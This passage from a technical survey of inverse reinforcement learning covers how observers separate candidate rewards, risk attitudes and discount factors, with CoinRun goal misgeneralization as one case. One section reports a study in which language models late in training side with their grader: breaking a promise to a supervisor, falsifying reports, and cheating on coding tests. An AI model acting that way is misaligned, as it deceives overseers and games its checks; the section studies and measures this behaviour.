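With a long list, it can be quicker to calculate D directly from the observed policy, because the observer solves one system of equations instead of one decision problem per candidate. The method comes from Kang's proof that a known reward for one action per state determines all the others. Setting the reference action's reward to zero turns the formula into V(s) = g E[V(s′)] − λ log π(reference action|s), a set of linear equations with a single solution. Putting V back into the formula gives D for every other action. For the policy of θ₁, this gives −0.2 for walking in and 0.6 for going on, which matches only one row of the table.

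### Conditions on the data and the temperature

The result requires exact action probabilities, which the observer can only estimate. Cao and colleagues use the simplest estimate, the fraction of visits to a state on which the agent took each action. This converges to the true probabilities if the agent keeps returning to every state. In the corridor the agent never returns, so the observer has to restart the agent many times.

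The observer also has to see every state. In May 2026, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour analyzed the case where some states go unseen, and extended the theory to infinitely many states and actions, such as a robot's possible positions and movements. They assume a fixed number of steps and allow rewards to change from step to step. Under these assumptions, two rewards give the same probabilities for whole paths exactly when they differ only by shaping and by changes at state-action pairs that the agent has no chance of reaching. They also show that every soft-optimal agent in a given environment has the same unreachable pairs, so the observer can find these pairs before watching the agent and check whether two candidates differ only there.

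A finite list avoids a difficulty described in the same paper, because an observer with L candidates can simply calculate all L likelihoods. Without such a list, the observer has to search for the reward that makes the data most probable, and when transitions are random, the search can get stuck at a reward that isn't the best fit. In a small example with two states and two steps, the negative log-likelihood, which is lower for a better fit, is 1.29 for one reward and 1.48 for another, but 1.64 for the reward halfway between them. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open whether any efficient algorithm can make the best possible use of the data in such cases.

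In the plain corridor, the observer also has to know the temperature λ, since y = 2 with λ = 1 gives a 57% chance of walking, but so does y = 3 with λ of about 3.3. More choices reduce this problem because, when λ is unknown, two candidates can have the same policy only if one D table is a positive multiple of the other. No row of the table above is a positive multiple of another, so the four candidates are distinguishable even when λ is unknown.

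The temperature also determines how useful the extra information is. When the temperature is low, a soft-optimal agent behaves in practice like an exactly optimal one. At λ = 0.05, for example, an agent with y = 2 refuses to walk the plain corridor about once in 270 choices, while an agent with y = 3 refuses about once in 100 million. The candidates are still identifiable in principle, but an observer who watches 50 choices will probably see either agent walk every time.

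Economists usually assume that the agent always picks the best option, but that its tastes vary from moment to moment in ways the observer can't see. Kang proves that if these variations follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the agent makes each choice with the same probability as a soft-optimal agent, so the source of the randomness doesn't matter in that case. If the variations follow some other distribution, the formula gives the wrong rewards, however much data the observer has.

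### When the environment determines the reward itself

Several papers set a harder test, in which the observer must be able to recover the reward, whatever it is, up to an added constant. Cao and colleagues proved that this is impossible when the agent has an endless future and its reward depends on both state and action. It can become possible when the agent has a deadline and the reward stays the same throughout. On the last step, the agent's choices depend only on immediate reward. When more steps remain, they also depend on the value of later states, and the observer can use the change in behaviour to separate the two.

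Kim and colleagues study soft-optimal agents with deadlines in environments without random transitions. From a given start, such an agent follows each path with probability proportional to the exponential of the path's total reward, so the observer can compare the totals of any two paths from that start. To recover the reward of each step from these totals, the observer solves a set of linear equations, which has a unique solution only if the paths are varied enough.

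Kim and colleagues prove that if the agent can get from any state-action pair to any other, an environment with a long enough deadline separates the candidates exactly when no whole number greater than 1 divides the length of every loop. If the agent could be at any state-action pair after T₀ steps, a deadline of 2T₀ is long enough. Checking the loops takes time proportional to the number of possible transitions.

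A robot that has to move to a neighbouring square of a chessboard at every step fails this condition, because every loop has an even length. If g = 0.8, we can add 1 to the reward of every black square and subtract 1.25 from every white one without changing the robot's behaviour. From a black square, the changes are worth 1, then −0.8 × 1.25 = −1, then 0.64, then −0.64, and so on, so every path of the same length from the same start gains the same total. Letting the robot stand still creates a loop of length 1, which solves the problem. Kim and colleagues therefore advise neuroscientists who want to infer a mouse's preferences to build a maze where the mouse can stay still.

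Cao and colleagues found a related condition for state rewards without a deadline. Two states count as linked if the agent can reach either in one step from the same state. When transitions are not random, the observer can recover the reward up to a constant exactly when chains of links connect all the states. The chessboard fails this condition too, since the squares the agent can reach in one step from a given square all have the same colour.

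Kim and colleagues left open when the observer can recover even the total reward along each path if transitions are random. Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues (2024), in *Learning True Objectives*, give tests that work for any finite environment with a deadline. They write the soft-optimality equations for every reachable state and time step as one matrix, then find every change to the reward that leaves the equations satisfied. If the only such change is adding a constant, the observer can recover the reward up to that constant. The calculation takes polynomial time, whereas checking an earlier condition by Cao and colleagues takes time that grows exponentially with the deadline.

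Shehab and colleagues tried the test on a 5 × 5 grid with a deadline of 15 steps, where each move succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise leaves the agent in a random neighbouring cell or where it was. The reward was recoverable, but not when they removed the chance of staying in place. It was also unrecoverable when the agent started inside a strip that it could leave but not re-enter. In that case, the ambiguity was in the strip's rewards.

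For a finite list, all these conditions are stronger than necessary. The corridor fails them because the agent never returns to the entrance and adding a constant to both actions there changes nothing, but it still separates all four candidates. On the chessboard, two candidates have the same policy only if their difference matches the black-and-white pattern, apart from a constant. An environment that fails the conditions may therefore still separate the candidates on the list, and the way it fails shows which differences between candidates to look for.

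Shehab and colleagues' method is the easiest to adapt to a finite list because, as they note, the observer can restrict the result to any set of rewards. The observer calculates the undetectable changes once, then checks whether the difference between each pair of candidates is one of them. They apply the same idea to rewards built from known features. In one of the grids where the full reward was unrecoverable, they assumed that it depended only on the distances to a burger joint and a charging station. The reward was then recoverable in all four placements of the landmarks that they show, exactly in three and up to a constant in the fourth.

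### Choosing the simplest reward

When several rewards fit, some methods choose one by a fixed rule. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a least-squares criterion and gives guarantees for estimating the chosen reward from limited data. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Sparsity and Rank Priors*, prefer simple rewards. They consider agents whose rewards may change during an episode, which makes the ambiguity worse because the observer must infer a new reward at every step.

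One rule picks the reward that changes least often. The algorithm starts at the last step and works backwards, finds the longest stretch of behaviour that a single fixed reward can explain, then starts a new stretch and repeats. This provably gives the smallest possible number of changes, and it runs in polynomial time. The other rule picks rewards built from as few features as possible, without requiring the features to be specified in advance. That problem is harder, so the method solves an easier approximation instead.

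An observer with a finite list can favour simple candidates by giving them higher starting probabilities. If two candidates produce the same policy, though, choosing the simpler one is still a guess that the agent's behaviour doesn't support. However, if the first algorithm finds that no reward with fewer than two changes can explain the policy, the observer can reject every candidate with no changes or only one.

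Preferring the simplest reward does not always settle which candidate is right. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay describe an agent that moves from A to B, either because it likes B or because it dislikes A. Each explanation needs only one non-zero reward. If A and B are the only states, a reward of 1 in B and a reward of −1 in A differ by a constant, so they are duplicates. Now suppose the agent can also go from A to a third state, C, and must stay wherever it goes. An agent that likes B will choose B, while one that only dislikes A will be indifferent between B and C. The optimal sets now overlap, since going to B is optimal in both cases, but a soft-optimal agent would favour B over C only if it likes B.

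## Adding environments until every pair is separated

The candidates y = 2 and y = 3 lead to the same choice in a 3-step corridor but different choices in a 5-step one. The table adds two other corridor lengths, and the near reward is worth 1 in every case.

| Corridor length | Far reward if y = 2 | Far reward if y = 3 | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 1.28 | 1.92 | Walks in either case |
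| 4 steps | 1.02 | 1.54 | Walks in either case |
| 5 steps | 0.82 | 1.23 | Walks only if y = 3 |
| 6 steps | 0.66 | 0.98 | Takes the near reward in either case |

Only the 5-step corridor separates the candidates. An observer who tried only the 3-, 4- and 6-step corridors would not learn which candidate is true.

### How many environments a list needs

Suppose that for every pair of candidates, some available environment separates them. The observer picks any two remaining candidates, puts the agent in an environment that separates them, and drops every candidate for which the observed policy is not optimal. The policy can't be optimal for both members of the pair, so this drops at least one of them. The true candidate stays, because the agent's policy is always optimal for it. Each round therefore removes at least one of the L − 1 false candidates, so L − 1 environments are enough, or 35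 for a list of 36.

There is also a lower limit on the number of environments needed. If the agent has at most k possible policies in each environment, then m environments chosen in turn can produce at most k^m different records of behaviour. Each of the L candidates needs a record that no other candidate could have produced, so k^m must be at least L, and m must be at least log L / log k. With two possible policies per environment, five environments give at most 32 records, so a list of 36 candidates needs at least six environments.

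Whether the observer needs closer to 6 tests or 35 depends on how evenly the environments split the list of candidates. Suppose each of the 36 candidates gives a reward of 1 to a different room and 0 to all the others, and the observer can unlock two rooms at a time. An agent whose favourite room is open goes there, while any other agent is indifferent and may enter either. When the agent enters one room, the observer can rule out only the candidate that favours the other, so the observer needs all 35 tests. If the observer can put half of the remaining rooms behind each of two doors, every test halves the list, and six are enough. If the observer can open all 36 rooms and see which one the agent enters, one test is enough because it has 36 possible outcomes.

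When testing two rooms at a time, the observer should choose each test after seeing the result of the last, because a candidate that loses once needs no further tests, as in a knockout tournament. An observer who had to fix all the tests in advance would need all 630 pairs. If the observer left out one pair, an agent that favoured the first room could enter the second whenever the first was locked, and the observer could not rule out either candidate.

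This problem arises only because the agent is often indifferent. If any two candidates' optimal sets are either equal or disjoint in every environment, each environment sorts the candidates into groups. The observer can keep only the environments that split a group the earlier ones left whole. Each adds at least one group, and there can't be more than L groups, so L − 1 environments fixed in advance are enough.

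The corridor is a favourable case because each length separates the candidates above some value of y from those below it. Suppose the candidates are y = 1 to 10. The observer can start with a corridor of 8 steps, which the agent walks only if y is 5 or more, and then choose a shorter or longer one depending on the result. Three corridors chosen this way give as much information as all possible lengths. They don't always identify y, because 6 and 7 lead to the same choice at every length, as do 8 and 9.

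To separate 6 from 7, the observer has to change something other than the length. If a 9-step corridor has a 10% chance of leading nowhere, walking is worth 0.91 if y = 6 and 1.06 if y = 7. The same risk in a 10-step corridor separates 8 from 9.

### When the observer can build any environment

Amin and Singh worked out how quickly an observer can find a reward when there are no restrictions on the transition probabilities. They assume an exactly optimal agent whose rewards depend only on the state. Their method uses two actions, and if the agent has more, the observer makes each extra action a copy of one of the two.

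The first stage finds the best and worst states. The observer arranges the d states in pairs, so that in each state one action keeps the agent there and the other moves it to the paired state. An agent that stays in state s prefers s to the paired state or likes them equally, whatever its discount factor. One environment contains d/2 of these comparisons, so it halves the number of states that could be the best. About log₂ d environments are enough to find the best state, and the same procedure finds the worst. The two searches can share environments, since the observer can pair the states the agent chose with each other and the states it rejected with each other.

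In the second stage, the agent can never leave the best or worst state. In every other state, one action keeps the agent there forever, and the other is a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and the best with probability 1 − α. With rewards in normal form, the gamble is worth 1 − α per step. If the agent gambles, the reward of its current state is at most 1 − α, and if it stays, the reward is at least 1 − α. The observer then sets α to the midpoint of the remaining range and repeats.

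Each environment halves the range for all d − 2 states at once, because every state can have its own α. Reaching an error of e takes about log₂(1/e) environments. Together, the two stages need on the order of log d + log(1/e) environments, which Amin and Singh write as O(log(d/e)). With 16 states and an error of at most 0.01, the observer needs four environments for the first stage and six for the second.

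For a finite list, the method can stop as soon as one candidate is left. In the earlier grid of 11⁸ candidates, where the observer already knows the best and worst states, four environments are enough. Repeated halving reduces the 11 possible values for each of the other eight states to at most 6, 3, 2 and then 1. The observer should set the gambles between grid values, such as at 0.55, so that the agent is never indifferent. Three environments are too few whatever gambles the observer chooses, because two options in each of eight states allow 256 policies per environment, and 256³ (about 17 million) combinations of policies can't distinguish 11⁸ (about 214 million) candidates.

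Amin and Singh concede that such complete control is unrealistic. Someone who builds mazes for a mouse can move the walls, but can't make the mouse jump from one corner to another.

Moving the walls of a maze can still reveal a lot about an agent's rewards. In one example, an agent always takes a shortest path to a square x. It may value only x, or it may also value another square, y, and pass through it when this adds no steps. In a second maze, the observer learns that y is rewarding too. In a third, the agent goes to y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11, which gives the observer a lower limit on the reward at y relative to x.

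### Two environments for a soft-optimal agent

A soft-optimal agent's policy in one environment determines its reward only up to one number per state, as described in the previous section. Cao and colleagues proved that adding the agent's policy in a second environment often determines the reward up to a constant. The second environment must have the same reward but different transition probabilities, a different discount factor or both.

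The proof uses the earlier formula for the reward. Writing it out for each environment and setting the two versions equal gives, for every state and action,

λ log π₁(a|s) + V₁(s) − g₁E₁[V₁(s′)] = λ log π₂(a|s) + V₂(s) − g₂E₂[V₂(s′)].

The observer knows everything here except the two value functions, V₁ and V₂. With n states, there are 2n unknowns and one equation for each state and action. Adding a constant to the reward changes both value functions without breaking any equation, so at least one degree of freedom always remains. If it is the only one, the observer can solve for V₁ and recover the reward, each up to a constant.

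The equations leave something else open only if some other change to the reward is potential shaping in both environments at once. Such a change requires functions w₁ and w₂ that satisfy

w₁(s) − g₁E₁[w₁(s′)] = w₂(s) − g₂E₂[w₂(s′)]

for every state and action. Cao and colleagues call two environments "value-distinguishing" if only constant functions do this.

*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns this definition into a test that is easy to run. The observer puts the coefficients of w₁ and w₂ in a matrix and computes its rank, the number of independent equations. The observer can recover the reward up to a constant if and only if the rank is 2n − 1.

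The earlier example with states A and B is small enough to check by hand. The agent can stay or switch, and g = 0.8. Switching always works in the first environment and works one time in four in the second. Moving all the terms to one side gives these coefficients.

| Action | w₁(A) | w₁(B) | w₂(A) | w₂(B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Stay in B | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |
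| Switch from A | 1 | −0.8 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| Switch from B | −0.8 | 1 | 0.2 | −0.4 |

The product of each row with the vector of four unknowns must be zero. The first two rows give w₁ = w₂, so both can be written as w. The third row then reduces to 0.6w(A) − 0.6w(B) = 0, so w has the same value in both states. The fourth row gives the same equation. The rank is therefore 3, which equals 2 × 2 − 1, so the two environments together determine any reward up to a constant.

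A guarantee this strong is unnecessary for most finite lists, because a soft-optimal agent's policy in one environment usually separates the candidates. The guarantee helps when someone may have written a candidate to fit the data. Suppose λ = 1 and the agent gets 1 for any action in B and 0 for any action in A. It tries to leave A 69% of the time when switching always works, and 62% of the time when switching works one time in four. The short-sighted reward log π₁(a|s), where π₁ is the first of these policies, fits that policy perfectly but predicts 69% in both environments.

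Rolland and colleagues found that suitable pairs of environments are common. They generated 100 random pairs with 18 states and 5 actions, and every pair had the required rank of 35. On a 10 × 10 grid, raising the chance of moving to a random neighbouring cell instead of the intended one from 20% to 40% was enough to create a suitable pair.

Changing only the discount factor can also work, if the observer knows both values. Rolland and colleagues showed that two discount factors are enough exactly when a single environment would suffice to recover a reward that depends only on states. If transitions are deterministic, this is the previous section's condition that chains of links connect all the states. The example with A and B meets this condition.

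A third discount factor may be enough when two are not. Rolland and colleagues give an example with three states where both actions have the same chance of leading to state 3 and differ only in how they divide the remaining probability between states 1 and 2. The rank is 4 with two discount factors, one short of the required 5, but reaches the required 8 with three. The agent's next action can't affect its chance of reaching state 3 immediately, but it can affect that chance a step later, and the third discount factor supplies the missing information about how the agent values this later effect.

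In practice, the observer has to estimate the transition probabilities, and small errors can raise the rank and make two uninformative environments look informative. Rolland and colleagues therefore use the matrix's second-smallest singular value, which is close to zero when the equations come close to leaving another degree of freedom open. In the example with A and B, it is about 0.125. Their bound guarantees the conclusion if the observer knows how often switching works to within about 4 percentage points, assuming that staying always works.

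The two environments also need to differ enough. If switching worked 99% of the time instead of 25% in the second environment, the rank would still be 3, but the second-smallest singular value would be only about 0.0013. Cao and colleagues warn that the recovered reward is unstable when such a system is badly conditioned, because the observer's estimates of the policies always contain some error.

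### Why more environments of the same kind may add nothing

If every journey in a town starts with the same toll bridge, the routes differ in length but not in tolls, so a driver who hates tolls and a driver who doesn't mind them choose the same route. Observing more journeys in that town will not separate the two drivers, and neither will observing journeys in a second town with different streets but the same kind of bridge. Adding a town with one toll-free route might separate them.

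*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (July 2026) gives a condition under which a second environment rules out wrong rewards that the first cannot, for rewards that are weighted sums of features. For any two paths possible in an environment, the observer can calculate the difference between their totals for each feature. Suppose the second environment allows a difference that no combination of differences from the first can produce. Then some wrong set of weights fits all the feedback that the first environment could ever provide, but not the feedback from both. This holds even if the feedback includes comparisons between any two paths.

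A change in the weights can leave all the differences between paths in the first environment unchanged but, if it is large enough, reverse a comparison between paths in the second. If two candidates on a finite list differ only by such a change, the first environment can't separate them. Candidates that differ in other ways may still share an optimal policy there, so the observer has to check their optimal sets as well.

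In one of the paper's experiments, demonstrations in about four gridworlds constrained the reward as much as demonstrations in all the dozens available would have. Demonstrating in the rest would have taken the teacher more time without narrowing down the reward any further.

Rolland and colleagues describe how no number of environments is enough when part of the state, such as the weather, changes in a way that neither the agent nor the rest of the state can influence. If the agent gets 5 extra points on every rainy day, the bonus adds the same amount to the value of every policy, given the weather at the start, because no policy affects how often it rains. Some environments may be wetter than others, but within each one the bonus still makes no difference to the agent's choices. The same is true of a bonus that depends on the colour of the square under the chessboard robot, because the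 colour alternates whatever the robot does.

Rolland and colleagues used a windy grid with 100 cells and four wind directions to test the effect of adding environments. Each environment had its own odds of the wind blowing in each direction. The first four environments narrowed down the reward, but further ones did not narrow it any more. They conjecture that this limit depends on the number of wind directions.

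Despite the remaining ambiguity, a policy trained on the recovered reward was still optimal when only the wind distribution changed. Rolland and colleagues proved a general version of this for soft-optimal agents. If observing the agent in a new environment would not narrow down the reward any further, every reward that fits the earlier observations gives the right policy there. An observer can therefore skip an uninformative environment and still predict what the agent would do in it.

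For a finite list, the equivalent check is whether all the remaining candidates have the same optimal set in the new environment. If they do, the observer learns nothing from an experiment there and can predict the agent's choices without knowing which candidate is true, except for how the agent breaks ties.

Restricting the possible rewards can remove the need for more environments. Rolland and colleagues consider a firm that chooses how much to invest while its productivity varies for reasons it can't control. They use two environments with 400 states, which differ in how much productivity varies. The rank is 552, below the 799 required. But if the reward is a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and new investment, the same two environments determine the weights exactly.

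Observing more agents in the same environment doesn't remove the ambiguity either. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tran, Wan and colleagues, 2026) combines data from many agents with different rewards but policies that share some structure. This fills gaps in the data, because one agent may visit states that another never reaches. However, shaping each agent's reward would still leave its policy unchanged. To choose one reward per agent, the method requires the observer to know a weighted average of the rewards for the actions in each state.

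### Moving the coin in CoinRun

CoinRun is a simple video game in which an agent runs through a level, avoids monsters and other obstacles, and gets a reward for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agents' behaviour on these levels fitted the goals of reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level equally well.

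A follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), formally defines the two candidate rewards. One gives 1 when the agent first gets the coin, and the other gives 1 when it first reaches the right end of the level. The researchers trained their agent on 100,000 generated levels. The obstacles varied from level to level, but the coin was always at the end, so none could separate the two rewards.

Langosco and colleagues then tested their agents on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents generally ignored it and ran to the end. If reaching the coin and reaching the end are the only candidates, this behaviour strongly favours the second.

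How often the agent gets the coin is weaker evidence, because an agent with either goal may collect a coin that lies on the way to the end. In the follow-up, the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the trained agent may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava. The levels that separate the candidates are those where getting the coin requires a detour, and the trained agent didn't seek the coin out.

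The experiment can't rule out explanations that are not on the list. For example, an agent that wanted the coin but could recognise it only next to a wall would also run past it. Placing the coin next to a wall in the middle of the level could test for this.

Moving the coin during training, by contrast, changes what the agent learns. Langosco and colleagues found that agents ran past the coin less often in tests when more of their training levels had a randomly placed coin. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that spreading the coins over just the last 20% of each training level was enough for the agent to learn to find coins anywhere.

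### Changing what a language model believes about its grader

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning, with an automated grader that scores each answer. A model trained this way may learn to do what its developers and users want, or to do whatever it believes the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, the two kinds of model give the same answers. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated them by changing what the models believed about the grader.

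The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, started with harmless choices of programming style, such as whether to build a Python list with a compact expression called a comprehension or with a longer loop. They made two copies of each model and trained both on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded comprehensions while users preferred loops, and in the other's it was the reverse. The documents described only what each party wanted, not how AI models behaved, so that the models would have no behaviour to imitate.

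| What the model follows | Grader wants comprehensions, users want loops | Grader wants loops, users want comprehensions |
|---|---|---|
| The grader | Comprehensions | Loops |
| The users | Loops | Comprehensions |
| Neither, just a habit of using loops | Loops | Loops |

Both columns are needed to separate all three candidates, because either column alone would fail to distinguish two of them. The measure is the rate of comprehensions in the first copy minus the rate in the second, so a positive value means that the model follows the grader.

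An earlier version of the method taught models about only one party at a time. It failed because a model that learned what the grader wanted could infer that users wanted the same thing, and change its style to please them. Teaching the model that the two parties want opposite things rules out this explanation for the change in style.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights. They had trained one version to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. When the grader-pleasing model had to choose between the grader and users, for example, the gap was 81 percentage points. But on three other sets of tasks, the user-pleasing model slightly favoured the grader over users on average. The researchers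 attribute this to that model's training, and note that the original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader.

They then applied the method to four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the models sided with the grader more often as training went on. The trend was strong on two of the four main sets and mixed on the other two. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the results changed much less, which suggests that the models did not simply become more responsive to everything in the documents.

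Another test involved a choice with higher stakes than programming style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, but it could complete its task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Grader rewards completing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task completed |
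|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

A model that always followed its developers' leadership would keep its promise in the first condition and break it in the second. The late model did nearly the opposite, with a gap of 78 points in the grader's favour, compared with 16 for the early model. The late model's gap was also much larger in a second test, which involved deciding whether to falsify a report.

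The method also detected a difference between models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tests. The average gap in the grader's favour on comprehensions was 86 points in a version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat, up from 33 in the original. In Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 points to 15. Redwood had separately reported that the gpt-oss-120b version seemed to have internalised the training more.

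These gaps measure how strongly a model responds to one party compared with another, so they don't sort models neatly into those that follow the grader and those that follow people. The evidence for a rise during training comes from a single run, and training on the documents may have changed the models in ways the researchers didn't intend. The researchers tried to match the documents for length, variety and tone, but one party's documents may still have been more convincing. That could bias a gap's size, but it would not easily explain why the same documents had a larger effect on later stages of o3.

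## Separating candidates that differ in risk attitude or patience

So far, the candidates have differed mainly in what they find rewarding. But two investors who agree on how bad each loss would be may still choose different portfolios, because one considers the average year and the other considers the worst years. They may also differ in how much they value money now compared with money at retirement. An observer who ignores these differences can mistake caution for dislike of an outcome, or impatience for indifference to a distant reward.

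### Formulas for attitudes to risk

Work on risk usually deals with costs instead of rewards, so the agent looks for the option with the lowest risk. CVaR at level k, the average cost over the worst fraction k of outcomes, has the formula

CVaR_k(Z) = min over r of { r + E[max(Z − r, 0)]/k },

where Z is the random cost and r is a trial threshold. For the earlier gamble, which costs 10 with probability 0.1, the best threshold at level 0.2 is 0, which gives the same CVaR of 5 as before. At level 0.05 the best threshold is 10, and so is the CVaR, because the worst 5% of outcomes all cost 10.

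A spectral risk measure averages CVaRs at different levels. It also has a direct formula,

ρ(Z) = ∫₀¹ σ(u) Q(u) du,

where Q(u) is the cost at quantile u, so that only the worst tenth of outcomes cost more than Q(0.9). The weights σ(u) are never negative, never fall as u rises, and integrate to 1. CVaR at level k has a weight of 1/k on the worst fraction k of outcomes and zero on the rest. An agent that gives equal weight to the expectation and to CVaR at level 0.2 has weights of 0.5 on the best 80% of outcomes and 3 on the worst 20%, so it rates the gamble at 3.

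Let H(p) be the total weight on the worst fraction p of outcomes. For CVaR at level k, H(p) = min(p/k, 1). An option that loses x with probability p, and nothing otherwise, has a risk of x × H(p).

### Why two cost levels are too few

Cheng and colleagues proved that an observer can detect differences in risk attitude if the observer can choose environments freely enough. In the simplest version, the agent makes a single choice, and the observer sets the probability with which each action leads to each state. Each candidate consists of a cost function and a spectral risk measure. For any two different candidates, some environment separates them, so L − 1 environments are again enough.

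The theorem requires at least two actions and at least three states with different costs. If there are only two cost levels, as when a treatment either works or fails, the risk is the cost of success plus H(p) times the extra cost of failure, where p is the chance of failure. H never falls as p rises, so the treatment least likely to fail is optimal for every candidate, however cautious.

A cautious agent may be indifferent between two actions when other agents prefer one of them. For example, CVaR at level 0.2 is the same for a 30% chance of failure as for a 60% chance, because the worst fifth of outcomes are all failures in both cases. Cheng and colleagues overlook such ties in their version of the argument, but their conclusion still holds. Ties only add actions to an agent's optimal set, and the safest treatment remains in it, so the agents' optimal sets overlap in every environment.

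The other conditions matter less. Scaling the costs to run from 0 to 1 is harmless, for the reasons given earlier. Cheng and colleagues assume that no two states have the same cost only to avoid a tedious list of cases. They also require the weights σ to be bounded, which holds for any average of finitely many CVaRs as long as no level is zero.

### A common small cost against a rarer large one

With three cost levels, 0, c and 1, the observer can offer a trade-off. Action 1 costs c with probability p, action 2 costs 1 with probability q, and both otherwise cost nothing. An agent that minimises CVaR at level k picks action 1 if q is greater than c × min(p, k) and action 2 if it is smaller. Two agents with levels k and k′, where k is the smaller, therefore choose differently when

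c × min(p, k) < q < c × min(p, k′).

Let c = 0.5, p = 0.5 and q = 0.2.

| Agent | CVaR of action 1 | CVaR of action 2 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | Action 1 |
| k = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | Action 2 |

When evaluating action 2, the agent with k = 0.2 considers only the worst fifth of outcomes, all of which cost 1. The agent with k = 0.5 considers the worst half, most of which cost nothing.

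This works only if p is greater than k. If the smaller cost is rarer than that, both agents switch at q = cp, where the two actions have the same expected cost. The observer therefore has to make the smaller cost fairly common to separate two levels of caution.

### How a cost can pass for caution

In practice, the observer may know neither c nor k. Suppose one candidate has c = 0.5 and k = 0.2, and another has c = 0.25 and k = 0.4. The second is less cautious but minds the middle outcome half as much. The table shows the value of q above which each prefers action 1.

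| Chance p of the middle cost | Switch point if c = 0.5, k = 0.2 | Switch point if c = 0.25, k = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| 0.4 or more | 0.1 | 0.1 |

When p is 0.4 or more, the candidates agree for every q, and at q = 0.1 both are indifferent. At p = 0.2 and q = 0.07, they disagree. The candidate with c = 0.5 rates action 1 at 0.5 and action 2 at 0.35, so it picks action 2. The other rates them at 0.125 and 0.175, so it picks action 1.

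A natural way to ask about risk is to offer a choice between a certain loss (p = 1) and a gamble. The answers then depend only on the product c × k, so no number of such questions can separate these two candidates. When p is below every k on the list, the answers depend only on c, so the observer can use these unlikely losses to find c and then certain losses to find k. If the outcomes are sums of money and the observer is willing to take each loss at face value, c is already known and the certain losses are enough.

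### Why the switch points must differ somewhere

Cheng and colleagues use the same pair of actions to prove their theorem. If two candidates rank the states differently, the observer can offer a choice between two certain outcomes. If they rank the states alike, the observer keeps the best state, the worst state and one in between, preferably one whose cost c differs between the candidates. For each p, let the switch point t(p) be the value of q at which a candidate is indifferent, so that H(t(p)) = cH(p). If the candidates' switch points differ at some p, any q between them gives a separating environment.

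The proof must then show that the switch points can't match at every p. A shorter version of the argument uses the ratio R(p) = H′(p)/H(p), where primes mark the other candidate. If the switch points always match, going from p to t(p) multiplies H by c and H′ by c′, and therefore R by c′/c. Repeating the step brings p toward zero, where R must approach a finite, positive limit because the weights are bounded. If c and c′ differ, R grows without limit or shrinks to zero, a contradiction. If they are equal, R stays the same at every step, so it equals its limit for every p. Since R(1) = 1, the limit is 1, and the two risk measures are identical.

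Without bounded weights, two different agents can have the same switch points everywhere. Suppose one agent is risk-neutral with c = 0.25, and another has c = 0.5 and H(p) = √p, which gives unlimited weight to outcomes near the worst. Both switch at q = p/4 for every p. A slightly richer choice still separates them. Let action 1 cost c with probability 0.75 and 1 with probability 0.25, and let q = 0.5. The risk-neutral agent assigns the actions costs of 0.44 and 0.5, so it picks action 1. The other assigns them costs of 0.75 and 0.71, so it picks action 2. Cheng and colleagues leave the unbounded case for future work, but this example suggests that the assumption of bounded weights may matter more to their proof than to the result.

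### Separating a whole list with one menu

Cheng and colleagues show that when the losses are known and only the risk measure is uncertain, a single choice can be enough to identify it. For any list of L risk measures, there is a menu of L options, with 2L + 1 possible losses between them, from which each candidate picks a different option. The small menu below works for three CVaR levels.

| Option | k = 0.2 | k = 0.5 | k = 1 |
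|---|---|---|---|
| Lose 3 for certain | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Lose 5 with probability 0.2, otherwise 1 | 5 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| Lose 8 with probability 0.2, otherwise nothing | 8 | 3.2 | 1.6 |

The lowest risk in each column is in a different row, so the agent's choice identifies its level. With only two options, the observer would need at least two questions. But long menus make mistakes more likely, which is one reason Cheng and colleagues mostly use two options. They leave open whether one choice can ever be enough when the costs are also unknown.

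### Several steps and an unknown discount factor

For an agent with an endless future, Cheng and colleagues add the discount factor g to each candidate. The agent's lowest achievable risk from state x satisfies

V(x) = C(x) + g × min over actions of ρ(V(X′)),

where C(x) is the cost of the current state and X′ is the next state. The agent applies its risk measure afresh at every step, not once to the total cost.

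Applying CVaR to the total cost and applying it step by step can give very different results. Suppose an accident costs 1 but happens only if two successive checks fail, each with probability 0.3, and there is no discounting. An agent that applies CVaR at level 0.3 to the total rates the risk at 0.09/0.3 = 0.3. An agent that applies it step by step rates the risk at 1 once the first check has failed. Before the first check, it has a 30% chance of reaching that state, so it rates the risk at 1 then too. An observer who assumed the wrong version would badly misjudge how cautious the agent is.

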